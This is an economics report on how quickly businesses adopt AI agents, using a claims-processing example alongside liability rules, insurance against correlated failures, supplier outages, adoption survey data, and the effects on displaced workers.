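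A regulator may hesitate to suspend an agent if it knows that doing so will suddenly disrupt the many firms that depend on it. That hesitation protects the firms, but it also weakens the regulator's power when a fault would affect the most people. Regulators could avoid this dilemma by requiring firms to keep a tested alternative before they depend on the agent.

### Who pays for a mistake

If the agent wrongly refuses a customer's claim, the insurer still owes the customer the money under the policy, and blaming the software is unlikely to help it. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

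In a licensed profession, the person who signs can also be liable. Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns* reports that, according to the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, solicitors remain accountable when they use AI. In Utah, every prescription in the trials goes out under a physician's licence, and the company must either buy malpractice insurance that covers the AI or pay claims itself. At $4 a renewal, one $400,000 payout per 100,000 renewals would use up all the fees.

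Suppliers usually try to limit their liability. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renewed one drug every month would pay $24 in six months, so the cap would be $200. The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and exempting renewals from the cap. It now prohibits companies in its trials from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

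Contracts between businesses often cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. The average claims firm pays $150,000 a year for tokens. If a fault spoiled 5 percent of its cases for three months, at a loss of $200 each, the firm would lose $750,000 and, under such a cap, could recover at most a fifth of it from the supplier. If the supplier instead accepted full liability to all 1,000 firms, the same fault would cost it $750 million, or five years of its revenue from the industry. A supplier would charge a lot more per case to take that risk.

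The law is starting to put more responsibility on suppliers. New EU rules, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product, so a person injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The rules also cover damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses such as an unpaid insurance claim.

Firms would find it easier to decide whether to adopt an agent if they knew who would pay for its mistakes. A clear liability rule could therefore speed up adoption even if it made the supplier or the firm pay more.

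### Why a shared failure is hard to insure

A claims firm could buy liability insurance against the agent's mistakes. The insurer would rely on pooling, which works well when different firms' losses are independent.

Suppose the agent gets 1 percent of claims wrong, and each mistake is independent of the others. The average firm would have about 3,000 mistakes a year, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about 54, or 1.8 percent. All 1,000 firms together would have about 3 million mistakes, and chance would typically move the total by only about 1,700, or less than 0.1 percent. The liability insurer could therefore predict the total almost exactly and charge each firm its share.

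Identical copies of an agent can fail together. If the whole industry uses the same agent for all routine claims, it handles about 5.8 million a week. A fault that makes it mishandle 5 percent of them for one week affects about 288,000 claims. At $200 each, the loss is $58 million, or about $58,000 per firm.

The table compares two situations in which one liability insurer covers all 1,000 firms and each firm has a one-in-ten chance of such a week every year. In the first, the faults arise separately, for example in each firm's own connections. In the second, the fault is in the agent they all use.

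| What the liability insurer pays | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average over many years | $5.8 million a year | $5.8 million a year |
| Most years | $5 million to $7 million | Nothing |
| The worst year in a hundred | About $7 million | $58 million |

A shared fault doesn't change the average payout, but the insurer needs about eight times as much money available. If its investors want a 10 percent annual return on that money, the yearly premium rises from about $6,500 per firm to about $11,500. That increase is small for a firm that saves $1.95 million a year with the agent.

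Liability insurers could face a much larger loss. The same fault would cost $750 million if nobody noticed it for three months. The same model may also work in other industries, and if 100 industries of this size suffered the same fault in the same week, the loss would be $5.8 billion. Insuring more firms or industries makes losses more predictable only if they are independent, and it increases the loss from a shared fault.

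### Exclusions and new policies

Many existing business insurance policies don't mention AI, so an insurer may have to pay for a risk that it never priced. Some insurers are now excluding that risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI losses from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional cover, applying to any use of AI.

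In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to offer policies that exclude AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. In the same article, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the insurance industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not afford a single developer's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

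Other insurers have started to sell cover for AI risks. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began to offer cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by underperforming AI tools. Armilla tests the tool first, and the policy can pay if performance later falls well below the original level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly in July 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and regular audits.

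These policies could help a cautious firm adopt an agent, because an insurer with money at stake has tested it. They may also slow adoption. If the insurer tested one version of the model, a firm that switches to a new one may have to wait for another test before its cover resumes. An insurer can also limit its total payout for any one model. Once it has sold that much cover, the next customer has to choose a different agent or go without insurance.

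### Outages, unnoticed changes and cut-offs

Dependence on one supplier exposes a firm to outages as well as wrong decisions. On June 10, 2025, a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from the network, and ChatGPT and the company's API had problems for much of the day. For the average claims firm with 55 clerks, a full day without the agent would leave about 540 claims waiting. Clearing them would take each clerk less than four hours of overtime, so an occasional outage of this length is a poor reason not to adopt the agent.

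A change that nobody notices can do more harm. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One fault sent requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected under 1 percent of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model at first, but a later change raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour. Customers got no error message, and Anthropic's own tests did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

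A claims firm that had tested the model in July would have had no reason to test it again, because the model itself had not changed. Fixing the version number in a contract protects the firm from a deliberate upgrade, but not from a fault in how the supplier runs that version.

Suppliers also cut customers off for commercial reasons. In June 2025, after news reports that its competitor OpenAI was about to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to two Claude models with less than a week's notice. Windsurf could still buy some capacity through other companies, and Anthropic restored direct access after Cognition bought Windsurf instead. An insurer is less likely to be cut off this way, but a claims vendor that competes with its model supplier could be.

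### Backup suppliers

A firm can protect itself by preparing a backup agent that runs on another developer's model. For the large claims firm with 1,000 clerks, repeating the trial on past claims with the backup would cost about $24,000, while each month's delay in deploying the first agent costs $1.6 million. The firm would therefore lose far more by postponing the first agent until the backup was ready than by preparing the backup afterwards.

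The firm also has to keep the backup ready, which includes testing every change to the instructions on both models. A backup that hasn't handled a real claim for a year may fail when the firm needs it. Sending it a tenth of the claims every week would reveal most problems early. A model with published weights could be a good backup because its developer can't withdraw it, although the firm would still need someone to run it.

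Two suppliers can depend on the same third company. On November 18, 2025, a faulty file crashed software at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Many people lost access to ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. A firm using one of these websites as a backup for the other would have lost both. Before relying on a backup, a firm should check which data centres and network companies both suppliers use.

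Spreading an industry across two models limits the largest loss. If half the claims firms used each model, the fault described above would cost $29 million instead of $58 million. But either model could develop a fault, so the average yearly loss would stay about the same.

A second model can also reveal a fault quickly. Suppose the vendor with 600 claims firms sends 2 percent of their cases to both models, and the models normally disagree on 4 percent of those. The vendor would normally see about 70 disagreements per working hour. With the fault, it would see about 150, and could raise the alarm within an hour rather than a week. An average firm using the same method alone would double-check only 115 cases a week and see its weekly disagreements rise from about five to ten, so it might need another week to be sure. The second decisions would cost about a cent per claim, averaged over all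 claims. A fault in a shared agent affects all the firms that use it, but they can find it much sooner if someone combines their results.

### Rules on critical providers

Financial regulators already worry that too many firms depend on the same technology companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and most insurers since January 17, 2025. It requires each firm to keep a register of its technology contracts and consider whether it relies too heavily on one supplier. For important functions, the firm also needs the right to audit the supplier and a plan for leaving it without disrupting business.

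The act also lets European regulators supervise the most important suppliers directly. On the day of the Cloudflare outage, they published their first list of critical providers. Its 19 companies include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If an insurer uses a Claude agent through Amazon's cloud, regulators therefore directly supervise the company that runs the servers but not the developer that can change the model.

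These requirements take time to meet. If the contract terms and exit plan added two months to the large claims firm's installation, the firm would lose about $3.3 million in savings. The supplier's later customers should need less time, as with security reviews.

A small AI developer may struggle to accept audits by hundreds of customers. Insurers might then prefer to buy agents through the big cloud companies, which have lawyers and procedures for handling audits. Approval would be faster, but more of the industry would depend on the same few data centres.

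## How fast AI has spread so far

Most evidence on business use of AI since 2022 covers AI of any kind. A firm can count as a user whether an agent decides its claims or one manager asks a chatbot to polish emails. These figures are therefore a better guide to how many firms have started using AI than to how much of their work agents do.

### Breadth and depth across firms

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, most often to generate text. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but for only 1.5 hours on average.

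More than 90 percent of the executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89 percent said the same about sales per employee. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

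Executives can easily miss small effects. If clerks finish early and spend the extra time on other work, sales per employee may not change. The three years also began around the release of ChatGPT, so for most of that time firms had no agents that could do much on their own.

The US Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 percent saw no change, 2.3 percent an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, 94.6 percent reported no change. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar for firms of different sizes, so the firms reporting a decrease are unlikely to be mostly the largest ones. If they were, the job losses could be large even though few firms reported them. In the claims example, with the firm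 sizes used earlier, the largest 2 percent of firms employ about 18 percent of the clerks.

AI has spread unevenly within occupations. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which of those AI helped with. More than 20 percent of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but fewer than half used it in most occupations. More than 70 percent used it in only one out of six occupations, and AI use didn't exceed 70 percent for any single task.

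Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". People who do nearly the same work differ a lot in whether they use AI, so the technology's abilities can't be the only limit. One possible explanation is that a worker has to spend time learning to use AI on one task, but can then use it for others with little extra effort. This fits the survey, in which people who had used AI for longer also used it for more tasks. If the explanation is right, workers will come to use AI for more tasks even if models don't improve. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a summary of the research, reports that the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs has risen from 33 to 45 percent.

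Clerical workers use AI less than researchers would predict from what it can do. Bick and colleagues suggest that many have modest technical skills and face rules on compliance and privacy. An insurance clerk who handles customers' medical and bank details fits that description, so insurers may adopt an agent more slowly than its test results would imply.

### Why the surveys disagree

In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compared three American surveys from late 2025 whose results differ but could all be accurate. One found that 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, and another that 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The third, a survey of senior business leaders, gave a figure of 78 percent.

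Part of the gap comes from weighting. The 18 percent is from the Census Bureau's survey, which counts a firm with five employees the same as one with 5,000. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that the figure from that survey rises to 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms are more likely to use AI. By early October 2026, 40.7 percent of American firms with at least 250 employees were using it, compared with 21.1 percent of those with five to nine, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

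Survey wording also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent said yes. It then began asking about use in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18 percent. Treating the two series as one would show a surge in adoption that didn't happen. On October 19, 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence", which could shift the answers again.

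European statisticians ask firms about a list of specific kinds of AI, which may remind managers of uses they would otherwise forget. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* compares the European survey with the Census survey and predicts that 34 percent of American firms should be using AI, twice the 17 percent the Census survey found. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees, as the European survey does, made little difference.

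The person who answers a survey for a firm may not know what everyone else there does. Bonney and colleagues found that employees used AI for their own tasks in 23 percent of firms, sometimes without the firm formally adopting it. Only about 10 percent of businesses responded to this part of the Census survey, which produced 117,000 answers. Payment records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they have other problems. Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that 55.9 percent of American businesses in data from the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026. This figure misses free tools, includes unused subscriptions, and covers only Ramp's customers.

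Far more organisations use AI in some form than use agents. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. But only 40 percent of those at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said their organisation was scaling up agents anywhere, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent.

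Even firms that use AI mostly keep people on the task. In the Census survey, Bonney and colleagues found that 66 percent of firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks, and that 57 percent used it in no more than three business functions. Among firms that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71 percent had replaced only a small number.

### Records of what firms do with AI

Usage records show what people did rather than what they remember doing. In the study of ChatGPT Enterprise described earlier, Chatterji and colleagues matched 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations to employees' job titles, six months after each organisation signed up. Use was spread across departments, but early-career employees sent far more messages than senior ones. Among American public companies, those that bought the product were larger and spent more on research than those that didn't. The records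 can't show whether anyone acted on the answers, and they leave out AI from other suppliers.

To measure how deeply companies have adopted AI, Yu and colleagues extracted the paragraphs about AI from the annual reports that S&P 500 companies filed from 2016 to 2025. They had a language model score each company from 1 (no current use) to 5 (AI embedded across the business). In 2025, 11 percent of companies scored 5 and another 10 percent scored 4, which meant that they used AI in production and expected financial results from it. In 2022, only 5 percent of companies scored 4 or 5.

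Technology companies made up about two thirds of the top group, and only about 4 percent of companies in other sectors were in it. American law forbids companies to make materially false statements in these reports, so the figures are probably more reliable than press releases. But a company that sells AI can score highly without changing much of its own work, and an insurer that uses an agent to check routine claims might not think that worth mentioning to shareholders.

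A newer kind of evidence comes from the instructions people write for agents. Programmers share many of these "skill files" on GitHub, a website for storing code. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) compared about 888,000 of them with descriptions of nearly 18,000 occupational tasks, and scored 748 occupations by how closely their tasks resembled the files. Better-paid occupations scored higher among those that require at most a bachelor's degree, but lower among those that usually require a master's or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that experts' work may be hard to specify in advance, or that experts can choose not to write it down.

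Writing a skill file takes more commitment than asking a chatbot a question, but many of these files may never have run in a workplace, and their writers are mostly technical people who like to share. The scores rank occupations against each other, so a high score doesn't mean that agents do much of an occupation's work.

Anthropic's records come closest to measuring delegation. Appel and colleagues classified a million exchanges from August 2025 between Claude and the software of businesses and developers using its API. In 77 percent, the software gave Claude a task to complete with little discussion, which the researchers call automation. Another 12 percent looked like collaboration. Among people chatting with Claude directly, the split between automation and collaboration was about even. About 44 percent of the API exchanges involved computing and mathematical work, and about 10 percent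 office and administrative work.

The 77 percent is a share of Claude's exchanges, so it doesn't measure what share of any firm's work Claude did. A task can also count as automation in this sense even if nobody was previously paid to do it. If a shop has Claude sort a million old customer reviews that nobody would have read, sorting each review counts as automation, but no employee has lost any work.

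Anthropic (2026) repeated the analysis with data from February 2026 and found that the automated share of API traffic had fallen sharply. Over the same period, coding had moved from the chat product to the API, mainly through Claude Code, which splits one job into many small requests. The fall may therefore reflect a different mix of requests more than a change in how much businesses delegate. Anthropic also found that the shares of two kinds of automated work, sales outreach and financial trading, had at least doubled.

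People delegate more when a product makes it easy. A later Anthropic analysis looked at sessions that produced a blog post or an article. The median session took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's chat and office products, but only a single prompt in Claude Code.

### Why revenue is a poor measure

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. This roughly tenfold yearly growth is strong evidence that customers want the product, but it doesn't measure the share of any industry's work that agents do.

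In the claims example, an agent that handled every routine case for 50 cents in tokens per case would bring its supplier $150 million a year. That is less than 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the end of 2025, although firms had been paying clerks $3 billion for the same work. An industry could therefore switch completely without visibly changing the supplier's accounts. Revenue could also grow by $150 million without AI taking over any new tasks, for example if software companies had three agents review each piece of code instead of one.

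Some of the revenue comes from individual subscribers and some from customers who left a rival developer. Growth rates also look impressive when the starting point is low. If agents' share of a task goes from 0.1 to 1 percent, it has grown tenfold, but people still do 99 percent of the work.

### A rough pace for AI of any kind

Some of these sources report answers to the same question at two dates, which is enough to roughly estimate the 10–90 time under the logistic curve. The result depends on the final level of adoption, which nobody knows yet, so the table gives one estimate assuming all firms eventually adopt and another assuming only half do. The second Census series and its health care figures come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

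| Measure | Change | 10–90 time if all adopt | 10–90 time if half adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | 3.7% to 10%, September 2023 to October 2025 | 9 years | 8 years |
| US firms using AI in any function | 17.3% to 24.6%, November 2025 to early October 2026 | 9 years | 6 years |
| US health care and social assistance firms, any function | 18.1% to 27.6%, same period | 7 years | 5 years |
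| S&P 500 companies scoring 4 or 5 | 5% to 21%, 2022 to 2025 | 8 years | 7 years |
| Large organisations scaling agents | 27% to 40%, 2025 to 2026 | 7 years | 4 years |

The two Census series use different questions, but they give nearly the same pace of adoption if all firms eventually adopt AI. That pace, κ ≈ 0.5, lies between the slow and fast paths in the first section and is much too slow for AI to spread across an industry within months.

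Two data points can't confirm that adoption follows the curve, and smaller organisations' use of agents doesn't follow it, since it stayed at 22 percent. The table also counts any firm that uses AI, even slightly. If AI's share of the work within those firms rises along the same curve, its share of the work across all firms would reach one half almost two years after half the firms had adopted it. But the average over all firms includes restaurants and builders, which have little use for most agents, so a single occupation whose work suits AI could change much faster.

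### Software developers

GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, in June 2021 and began selling it a year later. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of them each year. The share who said they used AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in 2024 and about 79 percent in 2025.

If nearly all programmers eventually use such tools, the 10–90 time is probably nearer four years than five. The curve implied by these figures reaches 90 percent in the summer of 2026, about five years after the preview. Five years is an upper limit, because few people had access to the preview and use probably passed 10 percent later. The curve itself gives a 10–90 time of about six years, but it passes 10 percent in late 2020, before Copilot existed, so the early rise must have been steeper. Stack Overflow's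 respondents choose to take part, so they may be keener on new tools than other programmers.

AI's share of code has grown more slowly than the share of programmers who use it. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to millions of changes on GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of American programmers' new Python functions at the end of 2024, up from about 5 percent in 2022. Coding agents came later, and in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 31 percent of programmers used them at least occasionally. Tinkoff and colleagues found that by mid-2026 about two in ten organisations, and 31 percent of large ones, were scaling up coding agents.

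Programmers kept adopting the tools even as they grew more sceptical. In 2025, 46 percent of those surveyed by Stack Overflow distrusted the accuracy of AI's answers, up from 31 percent a year before. A randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 gave some reason to doubt the benefits. The 16 experienced programmers in the trial, working on projects they knew well, took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial shows that wide use doesn't prove a technology saves time.

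About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs, such as tokens, limited their use of AI. But there are few signs that companies are giving up coding agents. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product because it could build its own with such agents.

Programmers took up these tools quickly partly because they could often install an assistant without asking anyone, their programs were already stored as files, and automatic tests caught many mistakes. They have been slower to hand over whole changes to AI because a maintainer may reject code that passes its tests, as the scores on FrontierCode show.

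### Customer support

Support centres first used AI to assist their staff. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a large software company that introduced such a tool in stages from late 2020. The tool suggested replies based on each chat, and workers could use, edit or ignore them. Because some workers received the tool months before others, the researchers could compare workers with and without it over the same period.

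Workers with the tool resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. New and less skilled workers gained much more, while the best workers sped up slightly and the quality of their work fell slightly. The tool was trained on the best workers' past chats, so beginners seem to have picked up some of their methods from it. At that rate, a company could resolve the same number of issues in 13 percent fewer hours, but it would still need a person on every chat.

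In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant built on OpenAI's models had handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, in its first month of worldwide use. Klarna said the assistant did as much work as 700 full-time staff and solved customers' problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and that fewer customers came back with the same problem.

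Klarna's own figures suggest that the assistant took over less than two thirds of the work. If 700 people had handled 2.3 million chats in a month, each would have handled about one every three minutes. Either many of those chats were very short, or staff normally handle several at once. The assistant probably took the simplest questions and left staff with the longer ones and any phone calls.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna gave up the idea of managing with ever fewer people and began recruiting remote workers on flexible hours, so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the AI assistant, though many commentators took the hiring as proof that the AI had failed. The workload handled by the AI continued to grow, and in November 2025 Klarna said the assistant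 was doing the work of 853 full-time staff. All these figures come from Klarna, which was preparing to sell shares to the public for much of this period and wanted to look efficient.

Other companies have had mixed results. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that agents had let it cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells such agents, so it had a reason to publicise the cut. A month earlier, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia had apologised for deciding to cut 45 support jobs and reversed the decision. It had planned the cuts after introducing an AI system for phone calls, which it said reduced the number of calls its staff received. The staff's union said that calls were increasing and that managers were asking people to work overtime.

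Such large cuts seem to be uncommon. The research firm Gartner reported in December 2025 that only a fifth of the customer service leaders it surveyed had reduced staff because of AI. We have no reliable data over time on the share of cases that AI agents resolve alone, partly because companies define a resolved case differently, and some may count a customer who gives up on a chatbot as a success. Any 10–90 time for the industry would therefore be guesswork.

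Klarna's experience shows that an agent can take over a large share of one company's cases almost at once. Klarna's chats already arrived as text in a single system, the company could send every chat to the assistant first, and staff could take over the ones the assistant couldn't handle. A claims firm has a similar advantage if its routine cases are easy to recognise.

### Clinical notes

Doctors write a note after almost every visit, often in the evening. An AI scribe records the conversation with the patient's permission and drafts the note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. Earlier versions relied on people to check the drafts, but in 2023 Microsoft and others began selling products that produced a draft within seconds.

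Health systems took up AI scribes very quickly. Poon and colleagues, in *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2025), surveyed 43 American health systems in the autumn of 2024. AI scribes were the only use of AI in the survey that all 43 were at least working on, and 53 percent reported a high degree of success with AI for clinical documentation. The sample was small and favoured large organisations, and some of the health systems were only running trials.

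The best-documented large rollout was at the Permanente Medical Group, which employs doctors in northern California. It offered an AI scribe to its doctors in October 2023, and 3,442 of them used it in the first ten weeks. By the end of 2024, according to a later report by Tierney and colleagues, 7,260 doctors had used it in almost 2.6 million visits. That averages fewer than six visits per doctor per week, although many doctors started late and a smaller group used it heavily.

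Doctors who have an AI scribe may still use it in only a minority of visits. Lukac and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, were given Microsoft's scribe, Nabla's scribe or no scribe. Doctors used Microsoft's in about 34 percent of their visits and Nabla's in about 30 percent. Those with Nabla's spent about 10 percent less time on each note than doctors without a scribe, while Microsoft's made no clear difference.

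The time savings are small. The Permanente Medical Group estimated that its scribe had saved 15,791 hours, or about 22 seconds per visit, which is worth less than a dollar if a doctor's time costs $150 an hour. Health systems may still want the product because doctors like it. In a study of 263 clinicians at six health systems, Olson and colleagues (2025) found that the share reporting burnout fell from 52 to 39 percent after a month with a scribe. The study had no comparison group, and enthusiastic doctors may have been more likely to take part. But if replacing a doctor is expensive, a hospital could gain more from keeping a few who would have left than from the minutes saved.

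Regulators and managers have restricted some products. In June 2025 NHS England, which runs England's public health service, warned that hospitals and practices were using AI scribes that didn't meet its rules on safety and data protection. In the United States, a large health system can buy an approved scribe that works inside its Epic records software, so doctors don't need a separate program. A small practice has to choose a scribe and connect it to its records itself.

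The American Medical Association found that 21 percent of doctors used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes in 2024, up from 13 percent in 2023. These two surveys can't show how long adoption takes to go from 10 to 90 percent, because they cover only the early stage and combine several uses. Neither measures how many notes AI drafts.

Health systems could start using AI scribes easily because a scribe leaves the doctor in charge and threatens few jobs. But each doctor decides at every visit whether to switch it on. Klarna sent every chat to its assistant first, so customers and staff didn't have to choose it each time. That may help explain why the assistant reached two thirds of chats in a month, while the doctors in Los Angeles used their scribes in about a third of visits.

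## Displaced workers and the effect of speed

Once the agent does every routine check and people spend two minutes reviewing each case, the claims industry needs 55,000 clerks instead of 100,000. Those 45,000 jobs disappear whether the change takes six months or fifteen years. The pace still matters to the clerks, because a fifth of them, or 20,000 people, leave each year and insurers normally replace them.

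The table assumes that the agent's share of the routine work rises along the logistic curve, and that a clerk no longer needed at one insurer can fill a vacancy at another.

| 10–90 time | Hiring at its lowest | Clerks laid off in total |
|---|---|---|
| 14.6 years | 10,600 a year | None |
| 4.4 years | 3,800 a year | None |
| 1 year | None for 13 months | 21,000 |
| 6 months | None for 9 months | 30,000 |

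On the two slower paths, the burden falls on people who would have become clerks and have to find other work. On the faster ones, thousands of experienced clerks lose their jobs and look for new ones at the same time. The table somewhat understates layoffs, because people quit less often when jobs are scarce. If only a tenth of clerks left each year, even the 4.4-year path would involve layoffs.

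### A queue for new jobs

Most economic models of automation compare the economy before and after the change. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that such comparisons deal poorly with the time in between, when people may be out of work or have the wrong skills.

Levy Yeyati models that period for a whole economy. Firms eventually automate 35 percent of all work, and have already automated a tenth of that at the start. The rest displaces 31.5 percent of the workforce, however long it takes. The share of the workforce that loses its jobs each year is

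0.35 × κa(1 − a)

At its peak, this is 2.6 percent a year when κ is 0.30 and 8.75 percent when κ is 1.0.

Displaced workers then have to search, retrain or earn a credential. The number who complete this and move into new work each year is

M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

- M is the number of people who move into new work per year.
- U is the number of displaced people still trying to do so, in effect a queue.
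- Z is the capacity of the system, the most people it can move into new work in a year.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the rate at which each person would finish if the system weren't crowded. Levy Yeyati sets it at 1.26 a year, based on records of American training programmes, which means nine and a half months on average.

Suppose the system can handle 1,000 people a year. With 200 in the queue, about 223 finish per year, after an average of 11 months. With 1,000 in the queue, 716 finish per year and the average rises to 17 months. With 5,000, almost exactly 1,000 finish per year and the average is five years. Beyond that point, more displaced workers lengthen the wait without increasing the number who finish each year.

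Levy Yeyati's reference capacity for moving displaced workers into new jobs is 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, equal to the peak rate of job loss on the slower path. On either path, 28 percent of the workforce loses its jobs while adoption rises from 10 to 90 percent. That rise takes 14.6 years on the slower path, enough time to move up to 38 percent of the workforce into new jobs, but only 4.4 years on the faster path, enough for at most 11.5 percent.

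People in the queue occasionally have a chance to leave the labour force, for example by retiring early or claiming disability benefits, and they take it if it is worth more to them than continuing to try for a new job. A long queue makes leaving more attractive because a new job takes longer to get. Lower pay has the same effect, and when many displaced workers arrive together, pay falls in the jobs they move into.

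### What a faster transition costs

Cutting the 10–90 time from 14.6 to 4.4 years raises the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good from 8 to 26 percent. In a workforce of 1,000, 315 people lose their jobs at either speed. About 25 of them never return to the labour force at the slower speed, compared with 82 at the faster one.

The fast path also delivers the benefits of automation sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that it would break even if full adoption brought a one-time increase in labour productivity of 12 percent, counting only market output, or 7.2 percent, counting welfare. The welfare figure is lower because people who stop working gain free time, which Levy Yeyati values at 58 percent of the earnings they give up.

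For comparison, Levy Yeyati uses three illustrative productivity gains from other research, of 1.4, 4.1 and 9.4 percent. Only the largest would justify the faster path on welfare, and none would justify it on market output. To justify halving the 10–90 time again, to 2.2 years, productivity would have to rise by a further 11 percent on welfare and 17.5 percent on market output.

These results come from a calibrated model, and nobody has observed an economy going through either transition. The 8 percent is an input, because Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings so that the slow path would match a January 2024 survey of displaced American workers. That survey was a snapshot, so some of the people it counted as having left may have gone back to work later.

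The result depends heavily on a few assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Productivity gain needed to break even in welfare |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2% |
| Twice the capacity | 3.4% |
| Half the capacity | 9.0% |
| Firms eventually automate 25 percent of work | 3.8% |
| Firms eventually automate 45 percent of work | 9.9% |
| Free time worth 30 percent of lost earnings | 9.5% |
| Free time worth 72 percent of lost earnings | 6.1% |

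Capacity is the hardest of these to estimate, because nobody has measured it. The reference level would mean about 4.5 million people a year in the United States. The main federal training programme taught only 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, but most people who lose a job find another without it. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect a bottleneck. It estimates that 6 to 16 million Americans may have to change occupation over the next decade, depending partly on how fast firms automate, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. About 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential.

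Levy Yeyati also assumes that automating one worker's worth of tasks always displaces a worker. But employers can cut jobs by not replacing people who retire or resign, as in the claims example. They have more time to do this on the slow path, so the model may understate the advantage of going slowly.

The model describes a whole economy, in which layoffs from one industry alone would cause little congestion. If every claims firm switched to agents within six months, the 30,000 laid-off clerks would take up less than 1 percent of the yearly reference capacity. There could still be a long queue for new jobs in a town where an insurer is the largest employer, or if many industries adopted agents at the same time.

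### When adopting early pays the firm but not society

Each displaced worker slows down everyone else in the queue, and the firm responsible doesn't pay for that delay. Levy Yeyati estimates that, at the peak of the slower path, one more displaced worker costs society 2.51 years of average earnings. The worker loses 1.22 years of this, and other people in the queue lose the remaining 1.29. If the firm waits five years, the total cost falls by 1.29 years to 1.22, partly because the system is less crowded and partly because the model gives less weight to later costs.

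If average earnings are $60,000, the saving is about $77,000 per displaced worker. With Levy Yeyati's discount rate, a firm would have to gain about $23,000 a year per lost job over those five years to outweigh it. The average claims firm saves $1.95 million a year and needs 45 fewer clerks, a gain of about $43,000 a year per lost job, so society would benefit if the firm adopted at the peak. If costlier errors reduced the firm's saving to $15,000 a year per lost job, the firm would still make money by adopting at once, but society would be better off if it waited.

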